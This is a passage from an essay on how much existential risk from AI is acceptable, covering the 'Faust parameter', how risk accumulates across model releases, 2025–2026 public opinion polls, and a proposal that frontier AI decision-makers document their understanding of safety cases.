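Aaronson, a computer scientist, was working at OpenAI when he wrote his post. In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 percent, which is over 6,000 times the limit Buck attributed to Compton.

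Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person finds acceptable. He won't give his own figure, except to say that it is far below the present risk, which he puts at well over 10 percent. He also says developers should have to show that the risk is small. He calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 deaths on average, but he doesn't rely on this figure, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known puzzles.

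A Faust parameter is useful only alongside an estimate of the risk. One reader told Aaronson that his position was inconsistent because nobody could reasonably put the chance of doom below 30 percent. Many people do put it lower, but the published medians range from about 0.1 to 25 percent, so we can't tell from them whether the risk from AI is within a 2 percent limit or far above it.

It also makes a difference whether the limit applies to each release or to all of them together. If a 2 percent risk is acceptable for GPT-5, the same reasoning seems to allow it for GPT-6, for GPT-7 and for every new model from other companies. Häggström warns that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below half at the 35th:

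0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49.

To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2 percent, each could carry only about 0.06 percent, or 1 in 1,700.

The risks may well not be independent. If every model had the same hidden flaw, and that flaw either caused a disaster at the first release or never mattered, 35 releases would be hardly more dangerous than one. Most releases are also small improvements, so the danger may come mainly from a few large steps. The calculation is therefore not a forecast of when a disaster would happen, but it does show that the total risk can keep growing even when the risk of each release is limited.

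Nuclear safety targets have the same feature. With 400 reactors, a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of core damage at each means about one such accident every 25 years. Societies can tolerate that because they survive the accident and improve the remaining reactors, which wouldn't be possible after human extinction.

A limit on the total risk would be safer but harder to apply. Someone would have to divide the permitted risk among competing companies, and a single reckless company could use all of it. No company can enforce such a limit on its rivals, so a government or an international body would have to do it.

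### What the public accepts

The most direct evidence on acceptable risk comes from a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94 percent expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The median Australian's Faust parameter for those benefits, in Häggström's broad sense, is therefore about 1 percent. The survey result partly confirms his guess that ordinary people would refuse such an offer, though he seems to have expected more to refuse.

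Eighty percent of respondents also supported a 10-year delay that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 percent, and a majority supported even 50-year delays. Someone who wanted only to maximise their own chance of reaching a good future with AI would reject the 10-year delay. At the world's current death rate, it would lower an average person's chance from 95 percent to about 92 percent. The respondents may care about their descendants, dislike the risk of catastrophe or doubt the promised benefits. They might also answer differently if they were told that some 600 million people would die during the delay.

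Noetel's headline claim is that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, so this would mean roughly 600,000 expected deaths a year from AI. That figure depends on forecasts nobody can verify, and it is about a hundredth of the number of people who already die each year. Noetel's claim that the public expects far more safety than AI developers can currently demonstrate is better supported.

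Most Americans also want AI to develop more slowly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent said it was developing too fast, as did 54 percent of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

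Until recently, few voters treated AI as a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from around the start of June, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Attention grew in September, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off what Axios calls an online panic, as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction (*AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

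None of these polls amounts to consent or refusal. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want anything from a few more tests to a permanent ban, and the United States and Australia together have less than 5 percent of the world's population. But the polls are evidence against any claim that the public has quietly agreed to the present course. Häggström wrote in 2025 that the informed, AI-centred elections he wanted didn't exist. A poll in which 6 percent of voters call AI a top issue suggests there were still no such elections in mid-2026.

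### Does whoever decides understand the decision?

Consent has to be informed, and officials or executives can't inform the public about a danger they don't understand themselves. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that each decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming to understand enough to make a particular decision and giving evidence that an assessor could challenge.

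The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and the reasons for considering this decision rather than another. Those reasons matter here because a board might fully understand whether to launch in March or June without ever asking whether to launch at all. The decision-maker would also have to be able to explain those reasons to the people who bear the consequences.

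Nobody can personally check every part of a complex safety case, so the proposal lets people rely on others if they say where they do so and why it is justified. For each thing they don't understand, they record whether the decision depends on it. An executive might safely ignore how a test works if only its result matters. But if the decision depends on an assumption the executive only partly understands, they must resolve the gap, justify relying on someone who does understand it, or not decide. Assessors could test understanding by asking the person to defend the safety case without AI assistance, or by showing them a plausible but flawed AI-written argument.

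The proposal's trials used a fictional robotics company and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument against superintelligence, and nobody has yet tried the tests on real decision-makers. Companies could reduce the statements to paperwork, as they can with any safety document. A strict assessor might also find that no one understands a superintelligence well enough to approve its launch, which would be a useful finding if made beforehand. A chief executive who passed every test would still need permission from the people at risk, just as a skilled surgeon still needs the patient's consent.
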